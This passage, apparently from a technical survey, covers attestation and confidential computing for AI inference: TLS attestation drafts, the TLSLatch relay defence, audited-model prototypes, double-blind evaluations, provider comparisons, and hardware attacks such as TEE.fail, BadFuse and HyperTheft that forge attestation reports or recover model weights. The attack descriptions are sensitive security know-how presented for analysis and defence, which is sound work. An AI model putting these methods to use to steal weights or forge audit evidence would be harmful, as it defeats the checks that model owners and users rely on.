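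Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026) still argue for early attestation in *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*. TLS authenticates a server by long-term credentials, which show nothing about the state of the machine, so they want the protocol to include attestation that supplies this information. Sardar and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal has changed what the attestation report covers and added repeat attestation after the handshake, but they object that the value it now covers still contains no shared secret and that the later attestation makes the earlier one redundant.

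People add attestation because they do not want to rely on whoever holds the server's certificate key, so attestation adds little if stealing that key defeats both it and the certificate check. This weakens the defense of early attestation that ordinary TLS also relies on the key staying secret. For AI inference, attestation after the handshake looks like the better choice, because providers such as Tinfoil already supply client software that can delay the prompt.

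None of this is a standard yet. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains TLS, publishes proposals as drafts that expire after six months at most:

- The authors of the original proposal for attestation in TLS withdrew it on July 23, 2026.
- Sheffer and colleagues' proposal for early attestation reached its sixth revision in August 2026. They intend it as a standard, and that revision expires in February 2027.
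- A separate draft proposes attestation after the handshake.
- Sardar and colleagues' critique is also a draft, meant only to inform. The September 2026 version expires in March 2027.

People on both sides of the dispute have also co-written a draft, *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026).

### TLSLatch

An operator who cannot change the application or the TLS software might find neither approach practical. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case with a system called TLSLatch, which aims to stop an endpoint-substitution relay. In this attack, the client accepts a receiver and sends it a secret request. The attacker reads the request there and forwards it to the genuine service, so the client gets a normal answer and sees nothing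 wrong.

Gu and colleagues identify two sets of conditions, either of which is enough for the attack:

T and R → attack

T and B → attack

T is the ability to pass the client's identity check, usually by holding the certificate's private key. R is access to a live protected environment that the client's policy accepts and that lets the attacker recover the request. B is a copy of the secret the genuine server uses to receive data under its report. An attacker with B can use an ordinary computer instead of a protected environment.

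If the attestation report covers the certificate key, an attacker who steals that key gets both T and B. Sardar and colleagues found this relay attack. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a service that runs AI requests on attested Apple hardware, keeps the two secrets separate and replaces the receiving key periodically. TLSLatch goes further by using a secret that belongs to a single connection, the server's exponent y.

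It works alongside an ordinary handshake:

1. A program in the VM watches the network traffic and notes each gʸ that a local server sends.
2. It gets an attestation report that covers a hash of gʸ.
3. A program on the client's machine lets the client's first message out but holds back everything after it.
4. That program hashes the gʸ that the client received and compares the result with the report.
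5. If they match, it releases the held messages and leaves the connection alone from then on.

If an attacker who has stolen the certificate key sends the client their own gᵃ, the program in the VM will not attest to it, because no local server produced it. If the attacker instead forwards the genuine gʸ, they cannot compute the connection's keys, because they do not know y.

TLSLatch's report contains no shared secret, although Sardar and colleagues consider one necessary to prevent relay attacks. Gu and colleagues prove on paper that a stolen certificate key alone does not let an attacker read a request. Their proof assumes that the program in the VM vouches only for values that a protected server generated and is using, and that y and the keys derived from it never leave the VM. They leave it to the implementation to ensure this. If it does, the public value gʸ seems to be enough to keep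 the request secret.

The measured delays are small. On a server with a Hygon processor, a Chinese chip with its own form of confidential VM, a 1-kilobyte request took 6.09 milliseconds from a Linux client, 13.04 from Windows and 10.53 from macOS. That was 2.89 to 5.84 milliseconds more than plain TLS. A 64-megabyte transfer took 0.4% to 4.6% longer. Duddu and He's models needed about two to three seconds to answer a question, so a few extra milliseconds per connection would hardly matter for AI inference.

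The hardware is a tighter limit when many clients connect at once. Each new connection needs its own report, which takes about 3.4 milliseconds to generate, so one machine cannot exceed roughly 300 new connections per second. In the test with 64 simultaneous connections, it reached 271 per second. A batch mode, which attests many connections with one report, reached 2,894 per second, but took more than four seconds on average to confirm the oldest connection in each batch. The client had already sent its request by then, so batch mode can reveal a substitution but cannot keep the prompt from the attacker.

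TLSLatch also requires the client's TLS connection to end inside the VM. If a gateway ends it earlier, the client still needs something like Tinfoil's encryption of request bodies.

### What a symbolic proof leaves out

ProVerif works on symbols, treating encryption as a box that opens only with the right key and a hash as a value that nobody can forge. This makes it good at finding mistakes in the logic of a protocol. According to Sardar, Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system thoroughly, but without formal methods, and did not find the relay attack. Xie and colleagues removed the checks from a ProVerif model of their router protocol one at a time, and each removal broke the protocol, which suggests that all the checks are needed.

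An attack that ProVerif finds is a concrete sequence of messages that anyone can try, and several IETF participants have reproduced the relay attacks. When ProVerif finds no attack, the result is harder to interpret, because it covers only the properties that the researchers thought to test. Sardar's earlier formal analysis, with other co-authors, found the diversion attacks but missed the relay attacks. The later work started from a version of the protocol that already prevented the diversion attacks, and that version was still vulnerable to the relay attacks.

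The model also describes the protocol as designed, so it can miss implementation errors. In August 2026, Cocos AI disclosed that its software could accept reports from AMD processors in which the data field was empty or missing, which left the report with no link to any connection. A model in which the client always compares the field would not reveal this flaw. Models also include poor randomness and side channels only if researchers add them explicitly, as Sardar and colleagues did when they let the attacker learn the server's key.

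The model also does not cover what the software in the VM does with a prompt. Checking that still requires a review of the measured code.

Finally, Sardar and colleagues modelled only full handshakes in which the server alone proves its identity. They left out handshakes based on a previously shared key, which TLS uses to resume an earlier connection quickly. Gu and colleagues also assume in their proof that resumption is off. An operator who turns resumption on would need a new argument that the resumed connection still ends in the attested VM.

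## What prototypes and running services have shown

In June 2025, Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge published a working prototype with a weight gate. It is meant to let a user confirm that the model answering is the one that got the published score, even when the model provider keeps its weights secret and the auditor keeps its test questions secret.

### Three protocols for an audited model

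The Attestable Audits system has three protocols. In each one, a fresh enclave attests to a temporary public key, and the other parties use that key to encrypt what they send.

1. **Preparation.** The provider uploads the full model, M. The enclave quantizes it into a smaller version, M′, hashes both, and signs a statement linking the two hashes. This step is optional, and exists because the audit enclave may be too small for M.
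2. **Audit.** The provider uploads M′ and the auditor uploads the test. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither party's code can interfere with the software that computes the hashes. It publishes a single overall score, R, with a signed statement, and shuts down.
3. **Inference.** Another enclave downloads the earlier statements and includes them in its own report, so the user sees the audit result before sending a prompt. The provider uploads the model again. If its hash differs from the audited one, the enclave shuts down. Otherwise it answers the prompt and signs the answer.

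Schematically, the three statements are:

preparation = Sign(H(M), H(M′))

audit = Sign(H(M′), H(test), R)

answer = Sign(H(M), prompt, response, R)

The pseudocode for the audit step omits R from the signed data, although the accompanying text includes it. This is presumably a mistake, but an engineer who copied the pseudocode would produce a signature that would remain valid with any score.

The preparation step also lets a provider serve the full model with a score measured on the compressed one. Schnabl and colleagues treat the compressed model as a valid approximation of the full one. In their tests, the compressed model gave toxic answers in 2.4% of cases and the full model in 2.6%. The compressed model answered 51.4% of multiple-choice questions correctly and the full model 58.9%, though the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in. A client who cares about a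 particular ability therefore needs to know which version the auditor tested.

### What the Cambridge prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B, an openly published model, at 4 bits per weight on AWS Nitro Enclaves. The enclaves had no GPU, so the model ran entirely on a CPU. They tested it with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, one for summaries, one for multiple-choice questions and one for attempts to provoke toxic answers. For comparison, they also ran the same 4-bit model outside an enclave and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

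| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary machine, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Ordinary machine, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| NVIDIA L40S GPU | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as GPU inference (5.80/0.12). The paper reports 21.7 times, but that figure compares the ordinary four-core machine with the GPU (2.61/0.12).

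The enclave itself accounts for little of that gap, since it reduced the speed by about 10% on four cores. The hourly price doubled because the host needs some of the machine's cores, so the researchers had to rent a larger machine to leave four for the enclave. The rest of the gap came from running without a GPU. At 1.84 tokens per second, a summary of the median length in the tests, 38 tokens, takes about 20 seconds.

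Loading the model took up to two minutes, and the design starts a new enclave for every user session so that no prompt can remain in memory. The prototype is therefore poor evidence of the overhead of a busy service, though it is good evidence that the protocols work together on real benchmarks. Schnabl and colleagues expected protected GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold.

### GLM-5.1 on eight protected GPUs

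In 2026, the Brussels think tank Pour Demain used Tinfoil's machines to test GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), writing for Tinfoil in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report that the protected mode added 6.7% to the running time in ordinary serving.

Pour Demain wanted to examine the model's internals as well as its answers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) had argued in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that outside evaluators need to study a model's internals to uncover hidden risks. The test therefore used vllm-lens, a tool from the UK government's AI institute that attaches hooks, small pieces of code that copy out the model's internal values as each layer runs. With the hooks in place, the protected mode added 33.4% overhead.

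The difference comes from how the processor controls the GPU. Generating one token takes hundreds of small GPU operations, and the processor has to start each one. The inference server vLLM normally records the sequence once and replays it with a single command per token. A replay runs entirely on the GPU and skips the hooks, so vllm-lens turns recording off. The processor then sends hundreds of commands per token, and in protected mode each one crosses an encrypted link.

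Measurements on another model separate the two causes. With recording off, protection added 33.1% without hooks and 38.3% with them. Turning recording off made that model about 3.6 times slower even without protection, so the tool an auditor needs to see inside a model slows it much more than the encryption does. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning recording off only for the layers that carry hooks, but leave this to future work.

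### Why published overheads range from 1% to more than 100%

In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) trace nearly all of the slowdown to communication between the GPU and the confidential VM. A protected GPU does arithmetic at full speed, but it cannot read the VM's memory directly. All data between them goes through a shared staging area, encrypted on one side and decrypted on the other. On an NVIDIA B300, starting one GPU operation took 7.4 microseconds in normal mode and 26 in protected mode.

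The overhead depends on how much arithmetic the GPU does for each crossing. With standard vLLM, the delay between tokens grew by about 30% when many users shared the machine and by more than 100% when few did. With inference servers adapted to the protected mode, it grew by as little as 1%.

One of those adaptations changes how the program that schedules the work reads the result from the GPU after each token. Normally the scheduler requests this very small copy and prepares the next step without waiting for it to finish. In protected mode, the request can block the scheduler until the copy finishes, which leaves the GPU idle. The adapted servers hand the copy to a separate thread, so only that thread waits.

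Most data points in these tests come from a single run in each mode, so small differences mean little. Tinfoil sells confidential inference, but its results are less favorable than NVIDIA's claim that Blackwell chips such as the B300 deliver "nearly identical throughput". According to Verma and Drean, NVIDIA published no measurements to support this claim.

Other groups' results fit the same explanation:

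- Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reports less than 1% added delay for a 32-billion-weight model on an H100, with inputs of about 8,000 tokens. Long inputs give the GPU a lot of arithmetic per crossing.
- Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found a loss of a few percent on the B200, provided that the operator configures the software correctly.
- Phala, which also serves models from confidential VMs, measured losses of 13–22% on a B300 when generating text with conventional models, and up to 25% with models that use only some of their weights for each token.

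Phala also found that the same vLLM software lost about 10% of its performance on a slower GPU and about 26% on the B300. A faster chip shortens the arithmetic but not the transfers across the link, so the relative slowdown may grow with each generation unless the software or the link improves.

A server with a weight gate has the same bottleneck when it loads the model. The usual fast route into a B300 slowed from 55.7 gigabytes per second to between 4 and 11, so the normally slower route, at 15 gigabytes per second, became the faster one. Sending a terabyte of weights to the GPU therefore takes at least 67 seconds instead of 18, and the dm-verity check adds more time.

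NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time step at start-up that doesn't delay individual requests. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source prototype that adds attestation, an encrypted client channel and verifiable software logs to a Llama-3 8B server. The prototype's own steps added time equal to a single-digit percentage of the time the GPU spent running the model. That figure excludes the overhead of the protected hardware, which the researchers measured separately.

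### A secret model and a secret test

The only example in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) of a test that kept both sides' secrets used a small language model. According to the paper, the technique needs large efficiency gains before it can work for frontier systems. The example was probably a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK institute, described in OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. That trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and public test questions, so neither side's secrets were at risk.

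In August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced a test that used secret model weights and unpublished prompts. Google supplied the weights, from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The industry group MLCommons and Singapore's AI safety institute supplied the prompts. The test ran on an NVIDIA H100 in Google's Confidential Space, with software from OpenMined, a non-profit.

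Both sides also wanted to hide some of their code, but a party normally has to read the other's code before trusting it with secrets. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) lets each side black out parts of its program. The enclave restricts the hidden parts to approved functions that cannot send data out, such as adding two arrays. It runs nothing until both sides approve it. Whoever rents the machine can switch it off but has no other privilege.

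Trask and colleagues state that an enclave fails only if the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. In this pilot, the evaluators were hiding their prompts from Google, which was also the cloud provider. Google's threat model for Confidential Space excludes attacks on Google Cloud itself, so the arrangement gives limited protection against deliberate cheating by Google. It protects much better against test questions leaking into training data by accident, and preventing such leaks was an important reason for the pilot.

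The report's figure of less than 5% overhead comes from a 2023 source rather than from the pilot. The score applies only to the weights that Google uploaded. A customer of Google's public service cannot infer from it which weights that service runs, unless the service attests to the same hash.

### Attaching a test result to a hash

The hash of secret weights identifies a model without describing it. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, published in October, proposes a certificate that links such a hash to properties of the model. The idea, known as property-based attestation, dates from 2004, but earlier versions needed someone to inspect the secret item. Here a program inspects it inside a trusted execution environment:

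1. An auditing program, whose code anyone can examine, receives the secret weights in a confidential VM with a protected GPU. It computes their hash, r, and runs a test, for example of how well the model resists malicious instructions hidden in its input.
2. The hardware signs a certificate covering r, the test settings and the score.
3. An open-source inference server in another confidential VM hashes the weights it loads and puts the result in its own attestation report.
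4. The client checks both signatures and both measurements, and confirms that r is the same in each.

certificate = Sign(m₁, H(r, test, score))

server = Sign(m₂, r)

Here m₁ is the measurement of the auditing program and m₂ is the measurement of the server. The client learns the score of the server's loaded model, but nothing else about the weights. Schnabl and colleagues reach a similar result with a server that refuses unaudited weights. Imamura's server only reports what it loaded, so the client has to do the comparison. In return, the owner can use one certificate for any number of servers, even on another manufacturer's hardware.

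The two programs must compute r the same way, because Modelwrap's root hash would not match a plain SHA-256 hash of the same files.

An owner can also run many tests and publish only the good results, because a certificate shows only that a particular test gave a particular score. Imamura therefore advises clients to specify the test settings they require. That may not be enough for a language model, whose answers can vary between runs. Unless the settings also fix the randomness, an owner could repeat the same test until the score was high enough.

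The certificate contains no nonce, because it records a finished computation and clients reuse it. It stays valid until the chip maker revokes the firmware version the test ran on, and then the owner has to run the test again. Imamura also recommends that a neutral party host the auditing program, since an owner with physical access to the machine has a motive to forge a good score.

Imamura has so far built only a small part of this. The prototype checks the syntax of a Python script and scans it for security flaws inside an Intel enclave, with no model and no GPU. The missing part looks feasible because the Cambridge prototype and the Gemini pilot both ran tests on real models in protected hardware. TikTok has also released ManaTEE, an open-source framework for testing a model this way without revealing it.

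A secret hash can be useful even without a score. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) considers a public agency that uses a model to help assess funding applications. If applicants knew the model and its scoring rules, they could tailor their applications to them. In Bicakci's design, a signed record links each application to the model, the rules and the resulting assessment. An appeals board can then confirm that the agency used the declared model and rules on an unaltered application. Bicakci stresses that the record does not show that the assessment was fair.

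### Tinfoil and Cohere compared

The running services differ most in whether their attestation covers the weights. Tinfoil mainly serves openly published models. Cohere, an AI developer, offers Model Vault Encrypted, which it describes in *Remote Attestation* and *Encryption & Key Management*.

| | Tinfoil | Cohere Model Vault Encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| Attested software | Firmware, kernel, start-up files, configuration and the container images it names | Firmware, kernel, inference software, container policy, GPU firmware and driver |
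| Weights | Root hash in the attested configuration | No weight hash among the listed measurements |
| Private key for receiving prompts | Made in the VM and kept there | Made in the VM and shared with others that pass attestation |
| Key to the weights | Public models need none | None listed |
| Public record | Source code, configuration, signed measurements | Source code, signed policies listing the approved measurements |

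A Cohere customer can check which software decrypted a prompt, but the listed measurements do not show which model that software loaded. If the container image included the weights, its digest would cover them. Cohere's *Security Model* describes the container images as open source, however, so they seem unlikely to include a secret model's weights. The measured code might check the weights itself, but a customer would have to read the code to find out.

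This limit is consistent with Cohere's promises, which are to keep prompts and responses private and to detect substituted code. Cohere also owns the models it develops, so it has no reason to withhold their key from itself. An owner who wants to put weights on someone else's machine needs attested key release, as in NVIDIA's reference architecture.

Cohere gives customers good tools for checking the software. On AMD machines, a program on the customer's side sends a fresh nonce and evaluates the evidence itself, but relies on NVIDIA's service for the GPU. On Intel machines, the program accepts a token from Intel's attestation service that is valid for a few minutes. Each response comes with a certificate that an application can verify. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* warns that the green shield in its app is not proof, because nothing ties the display to the customer's connection.

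These checks have two limits. The machines share their keys, so a second machine can answer a request encrypted for the first, and the customer relies on the first machine's software to have checked the second. Cohere also says that repeated attestation reflects the environment's current state. That claim is too strong because a new signature can cover an old measurement.

When Tinfoil serves a public model, an outsider can check the weights as well as the software. Tinfoil's router also publishes a list of every model it serves, with the expected measurement and the key of each machine it has admitted. A client that has attested the router can rely on that list.

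Tinfoil's gate applies only to read-only weight disks. Customers who run their own programs can also attach encrypted disks that those programs can write to. The attestation does not cover the contents of those disks, and the operator can restore an older copy without detection. A customer who kept a model there could unknowingly serve an older version with a valid report.

All of this comes from the companies' own descriptions, so it does not prove that the deployed code works as described. Bednar examined Venice's gateway and found that it continued after a failed check. No list of measured components would have revealed that fault. Some claims are easy to test. For example, a customer running its own program on Tinfoil could enter a wrong root hash and see whether the machine refuses to load the model.

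Other services advertise parts of the same arrangement. Phala's model catalogue page *glm 5* lists a version of Google's Gemma on attested H200 GPUs with signed responses. The signatures identify the weights only if the attested software has hashed them. Schnabl and colleagues compare their environment, which is published and can be rebuilt, to Apple's Private Cloud Compute. The comparison concerns the software and does not show that outsiders can tell which weights Apple is running.

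### The largest APIs

Most people who use AI through a large provider's programming interface (API) get no proof of this kind. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed vendors' documentation as of May 22, 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI documented no confidential inference. Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock did not offer it through their APIs, though both companies rent out machines that can run it. Anthropic had by then co-written *Confidential Inference Systems* with Pattern Labs, so it knew how to design such a service.

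The review left out Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, which Ansari treats as an OpenAI product repackaged by Microsoft. Bicakci describes a separate Azure service that runs a language model in a confidential VM and publishes a policy specifying the approved model.

Ansari attributes the gap to vendors' product decisions rather than missing technology, and expects they could close it within two or three years. The 2026 tests support this view. Google has run one of its own secret models in a protected environment, and Pour Demain's test worked with a model of 744 billion weights. A provider would still have to adapt its serving software to avoid the larger slowdowns, and decide how much to let outsiders check about its weights and server code.

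## Hardware attacks on a running instance

A running server needs the unencrypted weights to answer requests, so only the hardware stops the operator from reading them. Key release and the weight gate depend on the same hardware, because the broker and the client both trust reports signed with a key inside the machine. Since September 2025, researchers have extracted such keys with less than $1,000 of equipment, and in one case extracted the secret behind them with software alone.

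### What encrypted memory still reveals

The processor encrypts data on its way to the memory chips. Someone with access to the machine can still record the traffic with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that the unencrypted addresses in this traffic reveal in detail which parts of memory a program uses. Newer attacks also exploit the ciphertext.

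Suppose a program stores the value v at address a. The processor computes a mask T(a) from the address and, as Yuan, Liu and colleagues explain in *HyperTheft* (2024), stores

c = P(v ⊕ T(a)) ⊕ T(a)

Here P is the encryption function and ⊕ combines two strings of bits. Neither P nor the mask changes while the protected program runs, so the same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore tell when a value repeats without decrypting anything. If the program chooses among only a few possible values, the observer may be able to work out which ciphertext stands for which value.

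Intel's SGX, which protects single programs, originally ran on PCs and encrypted the same value differently on each write, but it covered only a few hundred megabytes of memory. Server processors may have to encrypt terabytes, and Goodin (2025) reports in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that this stronger method would slow them down severely at that scale.

### Attestation keys taken from the memory bus

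Three interposer attacks became public in September and October 2025. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap, and several of its members then extended the work to newer machines in TEE.fail, which Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe in *Poster: TEE.fail*. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, May 2026) introduced BadFuse, which works without physical access.

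| Attack | Target | Access | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX, older DDR4 memory | Physical | Under $1,000 | An attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 memory | Physical | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, current DDR5 memory | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key; on AMD, a program's signing keys |
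| BadFuse | AMD SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan processors | The host's software and firmware | None | The secret behind the attestation keys |

WireTap only reads memory traffic. Battering RAM also interferes with it by making several addresses point to the same memory location. According to Intel (2025), this gives an attacker arbitrary read and write access to memory that SGX protects. If an inference server ran there, the attacker could copy the weights directly or replace them unnoticed after the gate had checked them.

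TEE.fail matters more for AI services because it works against TDX, Intel's technology for confidential VMs. Intel's attestation relies on a small signing program that runs in protected memory, so traces of its key cross the memory bus. Chuang and colleagues recovered that key from a fully updated server after observing the program sign a single report. They could then sign any report they liked, on any computer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, notes that one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

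Earlier work had put the cost of tapping a memory bus at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues did it with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. Goodin reports that one version of the equipment fits in a 17-inch briefcase and that the attacker needs to connect it only once. The attack takes three minutes according to Goodin and about 15 according to the Ritual employee's post, so it would fit into a maintenance visit either way.

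TEE.fail achieved less on AMD machines. Chuang and colleagues did not obtain AMD's attestation key, because it stays in a separate security processor and does not pass through main memory. They did recover signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran in a confidential VM. For an AI service, such a key could be the server's TLS key, which a relay attack needs.

### Why a forged report is the worst case

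The operator can normally supply everything a key broker checks in a report except the hardware's signature. An operator with a stolen signing key can write a valid report on an ordinary computer, receive the model key there, and decrypt the weights.

An operator who steals the signing key gets an exact copy of every weight, and the attack does not involve the protected GPUs. The key is a short number that the operator needs to steal only once, so the theft takes the same effort whether the model has a billion weights or a trillion. Reading the weights out of a running machine would mean extracting hundreds of gigabytes.

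WireTap describes a close equivalent of this attack on a blockchain. Secret Network gave its master secret only to machines that passed attestation, and the researchers received the secret after joining its test network with a forged report. A weight broker that checks only the report applies the same rule, so there is little reason to expect it to do better.

Many brokers also request evidence from the GPU. According to Goodin, NVIDIA's reports do not identify the confidential VM that is using the GPU, so an attacker can present a report from a GPU in another computer. Chuang and colleagues combined such a report with a forged Intel report to run a language model application that passed NVIDIA's attestation outside any protected environment. They did not have to break the GPU itself, because NVIDIA's scheme relies on the confidential VM to establish which GPU it has, and the forged report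 described a VM that did not exist.

The client is equally exposed, because an operator with a stolen key can serve a cheaper model, read every prompt, and send a report with the measurement the client expects. Attestation after the handshake does not help, because the operator can also forge a report that covers the finished connection.

Replacing the attestation scheme would not be enough to stop an interposer. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret Network without a forged report, by taking the private key that a genuine machine used to receive the network's master secret. An attacker who recovered an inference server's temporary private key in the same way could decrypt the broker's reply.

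### A software attack on AMD's attestation keys

Shen and Qin's attack is even easier for an operator because it does not involve opening the machine. It defeats a mechanism meant to limit the damage from old, vulnerable firmware.

AMD's security processor signs reports with a key that depends on its firmware version. The chip starts from a secret root seed, stored in tiny fuses, and hashes it repeatedly. In a version simplified to one layer of firmware, the chain is:

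k₂₅₅ = root seed

kᵢ₋₁ = H(kᵢ)

Firmware version i derives its key from kᵢ. It can compute the values for older versions by hashing kᵢ repeatedly, but it can't compute those for newer versions because nobody can reverse the hash. An attacker who breaks version 10 should therefore be unable to sign a report that claims version 20. Anyone with the root seed can sign for every version.

Shen and Qin got their own code to run on the security processor by exploiting a decryption flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021. The chip blocked them from reading the fuses that hold the root seed, but not from writing to those fuses. They found two ways to recover the seed using these writes. They tested on EPYC 7413 processors from the Milan generation, the first to support SEV-SNP.

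The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to rewrite its firmware, which many servers allow through a remote management controller. A machine operator normally has both, and SEV-SNP is designed to withstand such an operator. AMD cannot exclude this attack from SEV-SNP's threat model as a physical attack.

Shen and Qin reproduce AMD's reply that no action was necessary because the attack depends on a flaw the company had already disclosed. That is a weak answer, since the hash chain is meant to keep an old flaw from compromising newer firmware. A new update would not help a verifier either, because the attacker can claim to have installed it. A weight owner who wants to rule out the attack has to refuse Milan processors. Shen and Qin did not demonstrate the attack on later generations.

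### Recovering a model from its memory traffic

An attacker without a signing key might try to infer the weights from what the hardware leaks. HyperTheft, by Yuan and colleagues, does this using repeated ciphertexts in encrypted memory. A neural network's intermediate results depend on its weights, so the pattern of repetition does too. The pattern does not contain enough information to recover each weight, and a few wrong weights can make a network useless.

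Yuan and colleagues therefore trained a separate network to generate weights for a substitute model, meant to do the same job as the victim, from a recording of the victim's memory traffic. Training took 30 rounds of 15 minutes on an ordinary graphics card, and the trained network worked on victims that had learned other tasks. The attacker needs to know only the type of input, such as chest X-rays, and the type of task.

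For tasks with two possible answers, a recording of one run was enough to produce a substitute that was right 77–97% of the time, compared with 90–98% for the original models. On a task with ten kinds of image, a simple substitute for a ResNet, a common image network, scored only 68–73%, although the paper's abstract gives 77–97% for the attack as a whole. Combining 21 generated substitutes by vote raised the score to 91–94%.

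The attacked models were small by current standards. The networks that Yuan and colleagues attacked in full have, in their standard versions, between about 60,000 weights (LeNet) and about 140 million (VGG). GLM-5.1, which Pour Demain tested on protected GPUs, is more than 5,000 times the size of VGG. Yuan and colleagues also simulated the recordings for all but the largest networks, because the tool for collecting them did not yet support the current AMD firmware.

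Size is only one reason the result does not carry over to large language models. HyperTheft handles a task with k possible answers by building k substitutes, each recognising one answer, but a language model chooses every token from a vocabulary that often exceeds 100,000. The attack also observes the CPU's memory, whereas a large model does most of its arithmetic on GPUs.

AMD has since added a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, which should block HyperTheft in its original form. TEE.fail gets around this feature by using an interposer to read the ciphertext from the memory bus. The interposer covers only one of at least 16 memory channels on the Intel servers, so it misses most of the traffic. That might not prevent model theft, because HyperTheft still got good results when its tool missed 63 of every 64 writes. But those gaps were spread across the whole memory, whereas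 an interposer misses entire regions, and TEE.fail targeted keys rather than models.

### Designs that protect only part of a model

Some designs save protected memory by shielding only the most sensitive layers and running the rest unprotected. Yuan and colleagues tested this on a Vision Transformer, an image network similar in design to a language model. They shielded its attention layers, which relate the parts of an input to each other, and then generated working replacements for them. With the replacements, accuracy was 91–97% on handwritten digits and 79–88% on small photographs.

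Partial protection made the attacker's task easier. The attacker could read the exposed layers directly and infer from their structure how the hidden ones were built. An attacker then has to replace only the hidden fraction of the model, and the rest still works as the owner trained it.

In 2024, Yuan and colleagues considered partial shielding necessary because large models did not fit into a trusted execution environment. Protected GPUs have largely removed that constraint on servers, but phones have far less protected memory, so designers still have to choose which layers to expose.

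### What an attacker could read from a GPU

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the weights as protected throughout their time in the processor's memory, on the links and in GPU memory. However, Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CLOAKLM* that NVIDIA's confidential mode encrypts the links but not the contents of GPU memory. The chip instead protects the weights there by controlling who can read them. Encrypting them would slow every calculation, because the GPU rereads them for each token.

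Jain and colleagues conclude that someone who probed the memory hardware, or bypassed the GPU's firmware, could recover the weights even in confidential mode. They infer this from the design and did not test it. Probing the memory would be much harder than in TEE.fail, because the memory is in the same package as the GPU and has no slot for an interposer.

The cited experiments used unprotected GPUs. In Hermes, attackers reconstructed a neural network without loss by recording traffic on the link between the processor and the GPU. In TunnelS, an attacker with modified driver software copied GPU memory through the idle capacity of the same link. Confidential mode should stop the first attack by encrypting the link and the second by denying access to the memory.

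The published attacks reach a large language model on protected GPUs through its key rather than through its weights in memory. This may be partly because the GPUs are hard to study. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), who reconstructed how NVIDIA's system works, describe it as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The lack of a published attack on the weights in memory is therefore weaker evidence of security than it would be for a system that many outsiders had examined.

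### Whether physical access should count

The chip makers do not regard the interposer attacks as failures of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope, and the company planned no entry for WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of flaws. AMD also considers them out of scope, so its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations. NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls reduce the risk to GPUs. Researchers often treat such attacks as out of scope too. For example, *PAL*M* (2026), a design for attesting properties of large models, excludes tapping the memory bus and physically swapping GPUs.

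Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Security researcher HD Moore made the same complaint to Goodin. Customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the machine's operator, who can open the case. Goodin counted more than a dozen organisations that made confusing, misleading or false statements about what the technology protects against.

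In a comment on Schneier's post, Rob Stubbs replies that the technology is mainly useful for protecting data from malicious software on the same machine and for showing what code is running. Stopping an attacker with a soldering iron requires anti-tamper hardware, like that in the special-purpose devices banks use to store keys.

The vendors' exclusion of physical attacks is reasonable if the machine is in a large cloud provider's data centre and the main worry is a hacked hypervisor or a dishonest remote administrator. The Ritual employee's post describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's sites. An interposer attack there would probably involve several people, any of whom might report it. KU Leuven warns that maintenance staff or a government could carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace, but this presumably means traces in the machine,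 not witnesses.

The exclusion of physical attacks leaves out the most important adversary when the server is on a customer's own premises. A company that licenses a secret model for use in its own server room can open the server and reach its memory slots, with no time limit and no guards to get past. An attestation report from a current Intel server in that room is good evidence about the software only if the weight owner already trusts the customer not to tamper with the hardware. RAND's requirement of physical protection for the most dangerous models is consistent with this.

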